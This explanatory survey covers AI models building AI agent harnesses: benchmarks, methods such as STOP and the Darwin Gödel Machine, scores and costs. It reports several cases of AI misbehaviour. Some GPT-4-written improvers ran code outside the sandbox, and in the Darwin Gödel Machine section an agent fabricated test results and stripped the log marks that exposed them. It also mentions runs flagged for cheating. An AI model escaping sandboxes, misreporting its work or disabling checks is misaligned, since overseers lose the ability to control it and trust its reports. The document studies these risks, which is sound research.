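# Can AI models design AI agents? Tests of agent building, cheating under pressure, and the risk of recursive self-improvement

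## What is an agent, and what does it mean for a model to design one?

An AI agent is a language model together with a program that lets it act over many steps, such as searching files, running commands, changing documents and checking the results. Engineers call this program the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. They have written nearly all harnesses by hand so far, but language models now write software well enough that researchers ask whether a model could do this too. To test this, researchers have a model work by itself in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, where it has to write or improve an agent. They then score that agent on tasks the model never had access to.

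### What the model does and what the harness does

On its own, a language model takes a text prompt, continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and stops. It cannot open a file, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that an agent's only memory between steps is whatever the harness puts back into the prompt.

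Suppose a shop's billing software applies a discount twice. Given only the complaint, a model can list the usual causes of such bugs and perhaps write a plausible fix for code it hasn't seen. Now suppose the same model runs in a small harness with a search tool, an editor and a command that runs the project's tests. The harness sends the model the complaint and a description of the tools. The model outputs a request to search the code for the word "discount". The harness runs the search, adds the matching lines to the prompt and calls the model again. This time the model outputs a change to one file, which the harness applies. The model then requests a test run. One test fails, the harness adds the error message to the prompt, and the model outputs a second change. Once the tests pass, the model writes a short message to the user instead of a tool request, and the loop ends.

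OpenAI's coding agent Codex works in the same way, but it may make hundreds of tool calls before it reports back, and every result makes the prompt longer (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). A model's context window limits the number of tokens in one model call, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a threshold. Somebody had to decide what the shorter version keeps, and a poor choice can drop information the model needs.

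*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares models and harnesses on medical tasks, gives a more exact definition. It defines an agent as a pair (*m*, *h*) of a model and a harness, where the harness consists of three procedures. *C* selects the text that goes to the model, *U* carries out the response and updates the record, and *T* checks whether to stop. A grader gives the agent's finished run a score between 0 and 1.

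In the billing example, *C* determines how many lines of search output reach the model. *U* determines what happens when a requested edit makes no sense, and *T* determines whether the loop stops when the model signals that it is done or only after the tests pass. An engineer can change any of these without changing the model.

### One model in several harnesses

Such choices can change a score a lot. For *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Scale AI's test of agent building, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) wrote a small, deliberately untuned harness for each of four benchmarks. They then ran the same model in five harnesses that anyone can download. The scores are averages over three rounds, on a scale from 0 to 1.

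| Benchmark and model | Starting harness | OpenCode | Goose | OpenHands | mini-SWE-agent | Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks), Grok Build 0.1 | 0.241 | 0.607 | 0.434 | 0.393 | 0.364 | 0.333 |
| OfficeQA (questions on business documents), DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.341 | 0.727 | 0.505 | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.687 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research in a fixed collection), DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.462 | 0.434 | 0.615 | 0.657 | 0.701 | 0.439 |
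| GAIA (multi-step general questions), GPT-5.4 mini | 0.000 | 0.469 | 0.207 | 0.508 | 0.172 | 0.202 |

On Terminal-Bench, the same model scored 0.241 in the starting harness and 0.607 in OpenCode. (The zero on GAIA means little, since the starting harness there is a stub that cannot answer anything.) On BrowseComp-Plus, OpenCode did slightly worse than the untuned starting harness. The size of its lead on Terminal-Bench also depended on how it was built and connected to the model. When the researchers built OpenCode from source and connected it through a generic client, it ran more slowly, timed out on 45 of 111 trials instead of 9, and scored 0.380.

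Zhang and colleagues argue that the harness often matters more than the model when the tasks are long and the models are of similar strength. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-repair tasks, in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point spread among six leading models in the standard harness.

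That claim goes too far for mature coding harnesses. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. They also reran the same pairings with nothing changed, which most earlier comparisons had not done. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, another software-repair benchmark, changing the harness flipped the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same pairing. On a larger set of 445 tasks, tested with four of the models, eight of the twelve differences between pairs of harnesses were within 5 points.

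They did find exceptions. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses with one Qwen model, apparently because it did not continue responses that hit the output limit. But it scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent with a DeepSeek model on the hard tasks.

Outside software repair, a model's scores can differ greatly between harnesses, by more than variation between runs can explain. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran MiniMax M3 four times on each task of LOCA-Bench, which requires planning over very long contexts. The model averaged 12.67 out of 100 in the Pi CLI harness and 87.00 in Codex CLI. But on a set of software repairs, Codex CLI was the worst of four harnesses for the same model, which scored 30.56 there and 62.78 in OpenCode.

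The choice of harness also affects some models far more than others. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long office tasks across languages, Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.698 and 0.923 depending on the harness, while GLM-5.1's score changed by at most 0.009. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested each of ten models with seven harnesses. It found that models scored higher on held-out tasks when the harness was chosen for each model than when one harness was chosen for all of them, in all 20 random splits of the data.

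So the best harness depends on the model and the task. Two polished coding harnesses may perform about equally well, but a thin or poorly matched one can prevent a model from doing most of what it is capable of. Tests of agent building usually start from a thin harness or a stub, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

### An agent whose product is an agent

*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an early test of this kind, calls the agent under examination the meta-agent. (Ursekar and colleagues call it the "optimizer".) The meta-agent submits a program, the built agent, to answer the maths questions or repair the software, rather than doing so itself. The built agent runs on a target model, which the researchers choose in advance and which is often weaker than the meta-agent's own model.

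This therefore involves two models and two harnesses. In one set-up of HarnessOpt-Bench, Claude Opus 5 runs in Claude Code and writes a harness for the target model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Neither model is trained during the process, so any gain comes from the code around the target model.

The meta-agent works in cycles. For OfficeQA, it begins with a program of about 130 lines that has three tools, a generic prompt and a limit of 24 turns. It reads the task and this code, runs the built agent on practice questions, looks for the cause of the failures, edits the code and runs it again. In one run, the first revision made the target model research each question three times in parallel and merge the answers. Later revisions repaired badly formatted tool calls, added notes on how to read certain tables, and raised the number of parallel attempts to six. Part of the gain from revisions like these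 comes from calling the target model more often.

Other gains come from finding and fixing a real fault. Ursekar and colleagues traced one such repair through a single question, which asks for the title of a 1980s television episode in which a smuggler is protected by diplomatic immunity and the main character helps the police catch him. The starting harness's search tool returned only the first 512 words of each document. The episode's title appeared far down in a fan blog that opens with a different production. The blog appeared in the search results at least 25 times in every round, but the agent never opened it. The agent identified the series, reached its 32-turn limit and guessed a title.

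Claude Opus 5 changed the search tool so that each result also included the passage that best matched the query. The title then appeared in the first search, and the agent answered correctly in all three attempts. The meta-agent never had access to this question, so it must have found the fault on other questions, and the fix also worked on this one. It is uncertain how much of the improvement came from the search tool, because in the same revision Claude Opus 5 also rewrote the prompt, allowed several queries at once and added a guard against running out of time.

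### Why the final tasks stay hidden

A fair test needs at least two sets of tasks, and HarnessOpt-Bench uses three. On the development set, the meta-agent sees the questions, the result for each one and a full record of what the built agent did, so it can learn why something fails. It uses the validation set to choose between versions, and sees only a total score there. It has no access to the held-out test set until it has named its final version. The sets are small because each evaluation means running a whole agent many times. The three sets have 17, 36 and 36 tasks for Terminal-Bench, and 49, 98 and 99 for OfficeQA. The Meta-Agent Challenge uses only a development set and a hidden test set.

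If the test tasks were visible, a meta-agent could write the answers into the program. The agent it built would get a perfect score but fail on new questions. Overfitting is a milder form of this problem that can occur without cheating, when a program does well on the cases that guided its design and worse on new ones. With 36 tasks, a single lucky success adds almost 3 points, so choosing the highest-scoring of many versions tends to favor lucky ones. In 115 of the 162 runs with a validation score, the final version's test score was lower than the best validation score during the search. Overfitting is one possible reason, though Ursekar and colleagues cannot rule out that the two sets simply differ.

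A raw score also depends on where the meta-agent began, so HarnessOpt-Bench reports the normalised gain, the share of the distance to a perfect score that the meta-agent has closed:

gain = (final score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

On Terminal-Bench, the starting harness scores 0.241 and OpenCode scores 0.607, so moving from the first score to the second would be a gain of 0.366 / 0.759, or about 0.48. A negative gain means that the meta-agent lowered the score. The Meta-Agent Challenge instead compares the final score with a human baseline, which is the score of a human-written harness on the same tasks. A better human-written harness makes this baseline harder to match.

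Hidden test sets guard against cheating as well as bad luck. Optimisation pressure is the strength of the push towards a higher measured score. It grows when a system can try many versions, when the result matters a lot, or when there are few honest ways to raise the score. Under such pressure, some models turn to reward hacking, which means raising the measured score in a way that defeats the purpose of the measure. In the billing example, deleting the failing test would be reward hacking, because all remaining tests would pass while customers still got the discount twice. Another form is exfiltration, which means taking protected data, such as the answers, out of where it is supposed to stay. Overfitting can happen without any rule being broken, so a low score on new tasks does not by itself prove that a model cheated.

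### Why researchers measure this ability

Harnesses are still "almost exclusively hand-crafted", according to Lu and colleagues, and they go out of date. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives an example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared the end of its context window, so the company's engineers added code that reset the context. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer did this, which made the resets unnecessary. Liu and Han report that popular harnesses now ship more than two releases a day. They also cite a study in which 35 successive releases of one harness brought no significant gain with the model held fixed and nearly doubled token use. Because this work takes so much skilled labour for an uncertain return, it is an obvious candidate for automation.

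A model that could do this work would automate part of AI development. The subject therefore bears on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces AI, so that each gain helps to produce the next. Lu and colleagues offer their test as a proxy for this, but it is a loose one. The built agents solve maths problems or repair software; they do not take over the meta-agent's job of designing a better agent. A high score shows that a model can make one improvement of a certain kind, but not whether such improvements would lead to further ones.

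Still, the skills involved are close to those of research. A meta-agent has to write and debug code, design experiments, read noisy results and decide which changes to keep, for hours and without help. Testing this also matters for safety, because the pressure for a high score can bring out misbehaviour, and it is much better to discover that in a sandbox than in a company's live systems.

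## How do existing methods automate the design of agents?

Methods that automate agent design all repeat a cycle of writing, testing and revising code. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) divides such a method into three components. The search space is the set of agents the method could produce, so a method that only rewrites prompts can never add a tool. The search algorithm determines which candidate comes next, and the evaluation function scores it. Since 2023, these methods have expanded from revising one short program to revising an agent's whole code.

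### STOP: a program that improves itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, let a model change a single program, the improver. An improver takes a piece of code and a function that scores it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Because the improver is itself a piece of code, it can work on itself. For that it needs a score of its own, and the researchers used the average score of the solutions it produces:

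û(I) = (1/|D|) · Σ u(I(u, s, L))

Here *D* is a set of tasks, *L* is the language model, *s* is the first attempt at a task and *u* is the function that scores it. Each round then applies the current improver to its own code:

I(t) = I(t−1)(û, I(t−1), L)

The improver prompts the model to write better improvers, tests each one on the tasks and keeps the best. The method relies on the assumption that a program good at improving other code is also good at improving itself, which may not be true.

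The main test was a puzzle called learning parity with noise, in which a program has to work out which bits in a string determine its label, although some of the labels are wrong. Average scores rose over one to three rounds with GPT-4 but fell with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only 3 of 25 GPT-3.5 runs gained 3% or more. An improver that GPT-4 developed on this puzzle also beat the original on five other problems. It raised the score from 21.2% to 75.1% on a type of logic problem, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on an assignment problem.

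Even at this small scale, one early scoring function gave an accuracy of over 1,000% because a program returned its predictions in an unexpected format. The researchers also had GPT-4 write 10,000 new versions of the first improver, and 0.42% of them appeared to run code outside the sandbox. An explicit warning did not lower the rate, which was 0.46% with the warning. In its code comments, GPT-4 typically gave efficiency as the reason for avoiding the sandbox.

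Zelikman and colleagues do not call this full recursive self-improvement, because the language model stays the same throughout.

### Automated Design of Agentic Systems: an archive of designs

STOP keeps one improver at a time. Hu and colleagues wrote an algorithm, Meta Agent Search, that keeps every design it has tried:

1. Put a few hand-written agents in an archive, together with their scores.
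2. Show the archive to the meta-agent and ask for an interesting new design, first as a description and then as code. The meta-agent reviews its draft twice.
3. Run the new agent on validation tasks. If it crashes, the meta-agent has up to five attempts to repair it.
4. Add the agent and its score to the archive, and return to step 2.

The meta-agent writes a single function that takes a question and returns an answer. The function can arrange model calls in any way. The researchers supply the surrounding framework, which is under 100 lines. In a run of 25 rounds on ARC, a set of visual puzzles, the best agent had several simulated experts criticise its draft answers. That design combined ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12, none of which had scored especially well when they first appeared.

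In 2024 the automatically designed agents beat the best hand-designed ones by 13.6 points on DROP, a reading test, and by 14.4 points on MGSM, a multilingual maths test. These results are now dated, because the hand-designed agents were prompting patterns, such as asking the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, and were far simpler than today's coding harnesses.

### Darwin Gödel Machine: an agent that edits its own code

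The meta-agent in Meta Agent Search stays the same even as the agents it designs improve. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead lets a coding agent edit its own source code, so the designer is also the agent being improved. The name comes from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on a benchmark.

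A run starts with one simple agent, which can execute commands and can view or overwrite whole files. Each round has three steps:

1. **Choosing a parent.** The algorithm draws an agent from the archive at random. Higher scores raise an agent's chances and existing offspring lower them, but the chance never reaches zero.
2. **Self-modification.** The parent examines the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature. It then writes that feature into a copy of its own code.
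3. **Testing.** The new agent tries 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more, and on SWE-bench Verified the best agents go on to 200. An agent that has lost the ability to edit code is thrown out. All others enter the archive, even those that score below their parent.

After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The agent could now view parts of a file and replace single passages. It also made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best one.

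Both the archive and the self-modification contributed to the gains. When the researchers kept the meta-agent fixed, as in Meta Agent Search, the gains soon tapered off. When they dropped the archive and always built on the latest version, one bad edit made later progress harder. The best agent's lineage includes two versions, from rounds 4 and 56, that scored below their parents.

The 50.0% is probably somewhat too high, because the search selected agents on the same tasks that produced the score. Results on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, give an idea of how large this effect is. The score rose 24 points on the 50 tasks used in the search, from 14.0% to 38.0%, but only 16.5 points on the full benchmark, from 14.2% to 30.7%.

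Much of the gain is real, though. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the search once gamed its objective. When its prompt grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as plain text instead of using the tool. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed when it had not run any. The researchers set the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix this, with a score from 0 to 2. To catch invented results, they had the harness mark every real tool call in the log, then checked whether the model imitated these marks in its own text.

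One variant reached 1.67 by improving the logs and filtering out invented tool use. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but the model still invented results. The agent had removed the marks from the log, despite an instruction not to change them, so the check no longer found anything. The code change replaces text marks with a more structured record, which looks like ordinary tidying, and nothing in it shows an intention to cheat. A search that rewards high scores will keep such a change whatever the reason for it. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agent, and they found this kind of gaming was more common when they left the code visible.

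A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The model and the rules for choosing parents stayed fixed. Later work has changed parts of this design. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by all of its descendants. *Hyperagents* (2026) puts the meta-agent inside the editable program, so the system can also change how it produces new versions.

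### Meta-Harness: a coding agent with the full record

A score shows that a design failed, but not why. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, estimate that earlier methods for optimising prompts and code gave the model between 100 and 30,000 tokens of information per step. Testing a single harness can produce up to 10 million tokens of logs, which is far too much for one prompt. Their solution is to save everything as files and let a coding agent search through them:

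1. Test a few existing harnesses on the development set. Save the code, the scores and the full record of each run in a folder.
2. Have the meta-agent, here Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, look through the folder and write one or more new harnesses.
3. Check that each new harness runs, test it, and save its results in the same folder.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds, then return the harnesses that offer the best trade-offs between accuracy and cost.

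The meta-agent decides which designs to study and whether to fix a detail or rewrite the whole program. The algorithm has no rule for choosing a parent, the earlier design that a new one builds on. In the most demanding setting, the meta-agent read a median of 82 files per round. A typical run tests about 60 harnesses in a few hours.

In one run, the first two candidates each combined a structural fix with the same prompt change, and both scored worse than before. The meta-agent treated the prompt change as the likely cause and tested the structural fixes separately. It later switched to a safer change that only added to the existing harness, and this produced the run's best candidate.

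Lee and colleagues tested how much the full record helps on a text classification task. When the meta-agent saw only code and scores, its median candidate reached 34.6% accuracy on the development tasks. Adding model-written summaries barely changed this (34.9%), but access to the raw records raised it to 50.0%.

The gains over human designs vary in strength:

- **Text classification.** On held-out test data, the chosen harness averaged 48.6%, against 40.9% for ACE, the best hand-designed one, and used less than a quarter of the context. Most of the gain came from one of the three datasets, which asks for the criminal charge in a legal case. On nine datasets that played no part in the search, the lead was 2.9 points.
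- **Olympiad maths.** A harness that looks up similar solved problems raised accuracy by 4.7 points on average across five models, four of which played no part in the search. But a standard keyword search already gained 3.4 points, so the new design added only 1.3.
- **Terminal-Bench 2.** With Claude Opus 4.6, the new harness solved 76.4% of tasks. Terminus-KIRA, a hand-written harness from which the search had started, solved 74.7%, and the best entry on the public leaderboard 81.8%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the new harness came first with 37.6%, ahead of Goose with 35.5%.

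The Terminal-Bench result is the weakest of the three because the search and the final score used the same 89 tasks. A lead of 1.7 points is about one and a half tasks, so it could come from lucky selection. Lee and colleagues checked the harnesses for task-specific text, which helps detect copied answers but doesn't rule out a lucky selection.

### Self-Harness: edits that must pass a test

In Meta-Harness, a strong model usually writes the harness for another model. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model could write its own harness. They let the model make only small edits to certain parts of the harness, such as the instructions, the tools and the rules for recovering from errors.

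In each round, the algorithm first runs the current harness on a development set and groups failures in which the same kind of behaviour led to the same kind of rejection. The model then proposes several different edits, each aimed at one group. The algorithm tests every edit on the development set and on a second set whose records the model never sees. It accepts an edit only if the number of solved tasks rises on at least one set and falls on neither. It then merges all accepted edits into the next version.

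The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, before and after, on both sets combined. AppWorld tests agents on tasks across several simulated apps.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42.2 → 53.9 | 46.0 → 52.5 | 48.6 → 58.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.0 → 36.7 | 19.5 → 41.5 | 22.5 → 52.2 |
| GLM-5 | 46.1 → 57.0 | 52.0 → 55.5 | 44.4 → 85.0 |

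All nine combinations improved on both sets, which is less surprising given that the acceptance rule blocks any edit that lowers either score. Zhang and colleagues call the second set "held-out", but it is really a validation set because it is used to decide which edits to keep. The study has no untouched test set. Some gains are also tiny, such as GLM-5's one additional success in 66 attempts on the second set of SWE-bench tasks. A jump from 44.4% to 85.0% is much too large to be luck, although the very basic starting harness left a lot of room for improvement.

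The accepted edits suit each model's habits. MiniMax M2.5 tended to explore without producing anything, so its new harness prompts it to write a first version of the required file early and intervenes after 50 tool calls. Qwen3.5 kept retrying failed edits, and in one run it deleted the file it was supposed to deliver. After a tool error, its new harness adds a reminder to create whatever is missing, and with that reminder the model delivered the file.

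*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trains the model's weights along with the harness. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way performed about as well as Meta-Harness on the text classification task, without help from a stronger model.

### Which early weaknesses remain?

*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) found three weaknesses in Meta Agent Search. The method made poor use of its earlier designs, its designs were too similar, and their benefits rarely covered the cost of producing them.

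**Learning from earlier designs.** The researchers compared three versions of the archive available to the meta-agent: all earlier designs, only the seven hand-written ones from the start, and the seven best so far. The best agents from each version averaged 52.2%, 55.9% and 55.2%, respectively, on held-out test questions from four benchmarks. The full archive therefore led to worse results than the one with no new designs, but most of this difference comes from MGSM, where the scores were 41.2% and 51.8%. The gap on the other three benchmarks averaged 1.3 points, and each version was run only three times.

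Newer methods do learn from earlier candidates. Lee and colleagues compared Meta-Harness with attempts that ignored all of them. With the same number of evaluations, the median candidate scored 50.0% with the full record of earlier candidates and 34.0% without it. Unlike in Meta Agent Search, the record now shows why a design failed, and the meta-agent picks out what it needs.

Putting everything into the prompt still seems to be a bad idea. In *LabBook* (2026), a system that searches for programs to solve mathematical and planning problems, doing so more than doubled the cost without improving the overall result. Looking up selected past attempts worked best, and making each attempt independently worked much worse. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) reports that a meta-agent without a log of past edits keeps rediscovering similar fixes.

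It also helps to choose which design to build on. *HarnessFlow* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) brought back a rule for this choice, which picks from the five best harnesses and favours those with high scores and those with few designs built on them so far. With 15 candidates each, HarnessFlow averaged 69.48% on the held-out test sets of six benchmarks, and Meta-Harness averaged 65.53%. HarnessFlow also had a library of ready-made components, but it still led by about 2.9 points without the library on the three benchmarks where the researchers tried this. They repeated the tests five times, but that does not show how much results vary from one search to another.

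El and colleagues found that the agents their meta-agent built mostly succeeded on the same questions, especially when the meta-agent saw only the best earlier designs. This overlap limits how much a system could gain by sending each question to the most suitable agent.

Some 2026 methods produce more than one harness. *HarnessPro* (2026) returns light, medium and heavy versions at different prices. *Dynamic Harness Search* (2026) assembles a harness for each question, and one of its variants uses one or two agents for simple maths and four or more for spreadsheet work. Neither result shows whether designs from one meta-agent still fail on the same questions.

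**Cost.** Suppose an agent costs *C* to design and *c* per question, and answers a share *a* of the questions correctly. After *n* questions, each correct answer has cost (*C*/*n* + *c*)/*a*. The design cost fades as *n* grows, but *c*/*a* remains. If a hand-written agent with running cost *c*′ and accuracy *a*′ has a lower ratio, the built agent never catches up. Otherwise it breaks even at

n = C / (a·c′/a′ − c)

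El and colleagues found that the built agents would break even on only two of the four benchmarks, DROP and MMLU, after about 15,000 questions. On the other two, the agents would never have recouped the cost of building them.

Automatically built agents have since become cheaper to run. With GPT-5.4 as the target model, HarnessFlow's harnesses averaged 83.58% on three benchmarks at $0.21 per task. Claude Code scored 80.85% at $0.67, and the starting harnesses scored 74.18% at $0.23. These figures exclude the cost of the search, but Hong and colleagues give enough detail for a rough estimate of it.

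On AppWorld, the search tested each of 15 candidates five times on each of 105 tasks, for a total of 7,875 runs. If each run cost about as much as one with the final harness ($0.25), the search cost about $2,000 plus the coding agent's fees. By the formula above, HarnessFlow would break even with Claude Code after about 3,300 tasks and with the starting harness after about 12,000. On TAU2-bench, a test of conversational agents, it would never break even with the starting harness, which is slightly less accurate but 25% cheaper.

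So automated design can now recover its cost much sooner when compared with a general-purpose product, but a cheap, decent starting harness can still be hard to beat on cost. Higher accuracy may be worth paying for even when it doesn't save money.

These methods spend most of their money on testing candidate designs. In a comparison on four sets of tasks in *MESH-Harness* (2026), Meta-Harness cost $195.05 in total, of which only $3.55 went to the final test. Newer methods therefore try to use fewer tests. On GAIA2, a benchmark for general assistants, *AutoSaddler* (2026) reached 67.7% on the development tasks after 391 runs, while Meta-Harness peaked at 61.5% after 1,400.

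## What did the Meta-Agent Challenge test, and how did models score?

In the Meta-Agent Challenge, Lu and colleagues give an ordinary coding agent, such as Claude Code, a description of the job, a way to test its work and a deadline. This agent, the meta-agent, decides what to build, how often to test it and when to stop, whereas Meta Agent Search and the Darwin Gödel Machine prescribe the cycle of writing, testing and revising.

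### A search under four limits

Lu and colleagues write the task as a constrained maximisation:

A* = arg max Score(A, D_test)

subject to

- development time ≤ T_dev and development cost ≤ R_dev
- test time of A ≤ T_test and test cost of A ≤ R_test

*A* is any program that fits the required interface, and D_test is the held-out test set. The development limits apply to the meta-agent while it works, and cost here means calls to models and tools. The testing limits apply to the built agent. Without them, a meta-agent could submit a program that makes thousands of attempts at every question.

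The meta-agent has no access to the test set (D_test), so it cannot measure the score it must maximise. During development, it sends the agent it is building to an evaluation service, which runs the agent on the development set and returns its accuracy and a list of the problems it solved. The correct answers stay in a separate container. Without a validation set, the meta-agent has to choose between versions using the same problems that guided its changes. In the verification phase, a script scans the meta-agent's files for rule violations, runs the agent it built on the test set and records a score between 0 and 1.

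Lu and colleagues set this task in five domains:

| Domain | Development set | Held-out test set | Target model | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition maths) | 60 problems from 2022–2023 | 60 problems from 2024–2025 | Qwen3-8B | 12 hours |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 591 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 198 questions from GPQA Diamond | Qwen3-8B | 12 hours |
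| LiveCodeBench (competitive programming) | 732 problems | 323 problems | Qwen3-8B | 12 hours |
| SWE-Bench (software repair) | 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified | 250 other tasks from SWE-bench Verified | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 hours |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | Terminal-Bench Pro | 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 hours |

Qwen3-8B is a small open model that fits on one graphics card, and each run in the three reasoning domains has its own card. In practice, model calls there are limited by how much text the card can generate in the time available. In the two agentic domains, SWE-Bench and Terminal-Bench, the built agents call Claude Haiku 4.5 through a commercial service.

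For science and command-line work, the development and test sets come from different benchmarks. Terminal-Bench Pro is also the harder of the two terminal benchmarks, and all the models tested on it in *Let It Flow* (2025) scored low. A change that helps on the development set may therefore barely raise the test score, even if the meta-agent hasn't overfitted to individual tasks.

### The AIME task from start to finish

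AIME is an American school competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The meta-agent starts in a Linux sandbox with a page of instructions, the public description of Qwen3-8B, some code for calling that model, and a template. It has to fill in one function, *solve*, which receives all the problems at once and a time limit in seconds, and returns an answer to each problem. The meta-agent can put any code inside that function.

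The instructions forbid using any other model or downloading AIME test sets. They also suggest techniques to try, including reasoning step by step, putting worked examples in the prompt, generating several solutions and taking a vote, checking the answer, and turning the maths into code. The task therefore tests whether a meta-agent can choose among known techniques, get them to work and tune them, rather than whether it can invent them.

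Suppose the meta-agent first submits a program that calls the model once per problem, and learns which of the 60 development problems the program solved. The meta-agent then changes *solve* so that the model attempts each problem 16 times and *solve* returns the most common answer. If the model gets a problem right in 40% of attempts and gives a different wrong answer in each of the others, a single attempt will usually fail, but the most common answer will almost always be right.

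But sixteen attempts take sixteen times as much work on the same card. The sample request in the instructions allows up to six hours for an evaluation, and the service runs only one at a time. A meta-agent whose program needs all six hours could test it on the full set only twice. It can also request a test on just the first few problems, which is faster but less precise.

AIME scores had plenty of room to improve. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that a training version of the 8B model solved 74.4% of the 2024 problems and 65.5% of the 2025 problems in a single attempt. Given 64 attempts, it solved 93.3% and 86.7% of them at least once. A harness that always picked a correct attempt when there was one would score about 20 points higher.

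Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best here. Its three runs produced agents that solved 46, 47 and 48 of the 60 test problems, compared with 45, 45 and 42 for the human baseline.

### Five averages above the baseline

Lu and colleagues tested seven models in the three reasoning domains and nine in the two agentic domains. They ran each model three times in each domain, which gives 39 averages. The models come from the first half of 2026. Ursekar and colleagues have since tested newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5, on similar tasks. The tables show the average score and standard deviation of the three runs, with averages above the baseline in bold.

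| Meta-agent's model | AIME | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 0.733 ± 0.029 | 0.597 ± 0.020 | 0.555 ± 0.011 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | **0.744 ± 0.054** | 0.572 ± 0.049 | **0.557 ± 0.043** |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | **0.783 ± 0.017** | 0.383 ± 0.332 | 0.446 ± 0.133 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.617 ± 0.174 | 0.541 ± 0.036 | 0.300 ± 0.204 |
| GLM-5 | 0.355 ± 0.094 | 0.542 ± 0.026 | 0.231 ± 0.078 |
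| Kimi K2.5 | 0.350 ± 0.335 | 0.257 ± 0.070 | 0.027 ± 0.021 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.306 ± 0.084 | 0.363 ± 0.147 | 0.260 ± 0.079 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.217 ± 0.185 | 0.296 ± 0.070 | 0.266 ± 0.056 |

| Meta-agent's model | SWE-Bench | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseline: Terminus-2 | 0.637 ± 0.030 | 0.326 ± 0.019 |
| Human baseline: OpenHands | 0.544 ± 0.008 | 0.285 ± 0.053 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.609 ± 0.064 | **0.393 ± 0.034** |
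| GLM-5.1 | 0.476 ± 0.045 | 0.255 ± 0.017 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.443 ± 0.201 | 0.262 ± 0.036 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.393 ± 0.126 | 0.232 ± 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.373 ± 0.136 | 0.296 ± 0.051 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.323 ± 0.173 | **0.345 ± 0.028** |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.293 ± 0.202 | 0.180 ± 0.039 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.245 ± 0.226 | 0.183 ± 0.034 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.004 ± 0.004 | 0.045 ± 0.051 |

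The count of five wins uses Terminus-2, the stronger baseline in both agentic domains. If OpenHands were the baseline instead, Claude Opus 4.7 would also win on SWE-Bench and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, for a total of seven. The averages include five runs that Lu and colleagues' auditing agent flagged for cheating, because the cheating did not raise their test scores.

Some of the five margins are tiny. To compare a margin with the noise, one can divide it by its standard error, which for three runs on each side is

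SE = √((s_m² + s_b²) / 3)

where s_m and s_b are the standard deviations of the meta-agent's runs and the baseline's runs.

| Model and domain | Margin | Margin in test problems | Margin / SE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Terminal-Bench | 0.067 | 6.0 of 89 | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, AIME | 0.050 | 3.0 of 60 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Terminal-Bench | 0.019 | 1.7 of 89 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, AIME | 0.011 | 0.7 of 60 | 0.3 |
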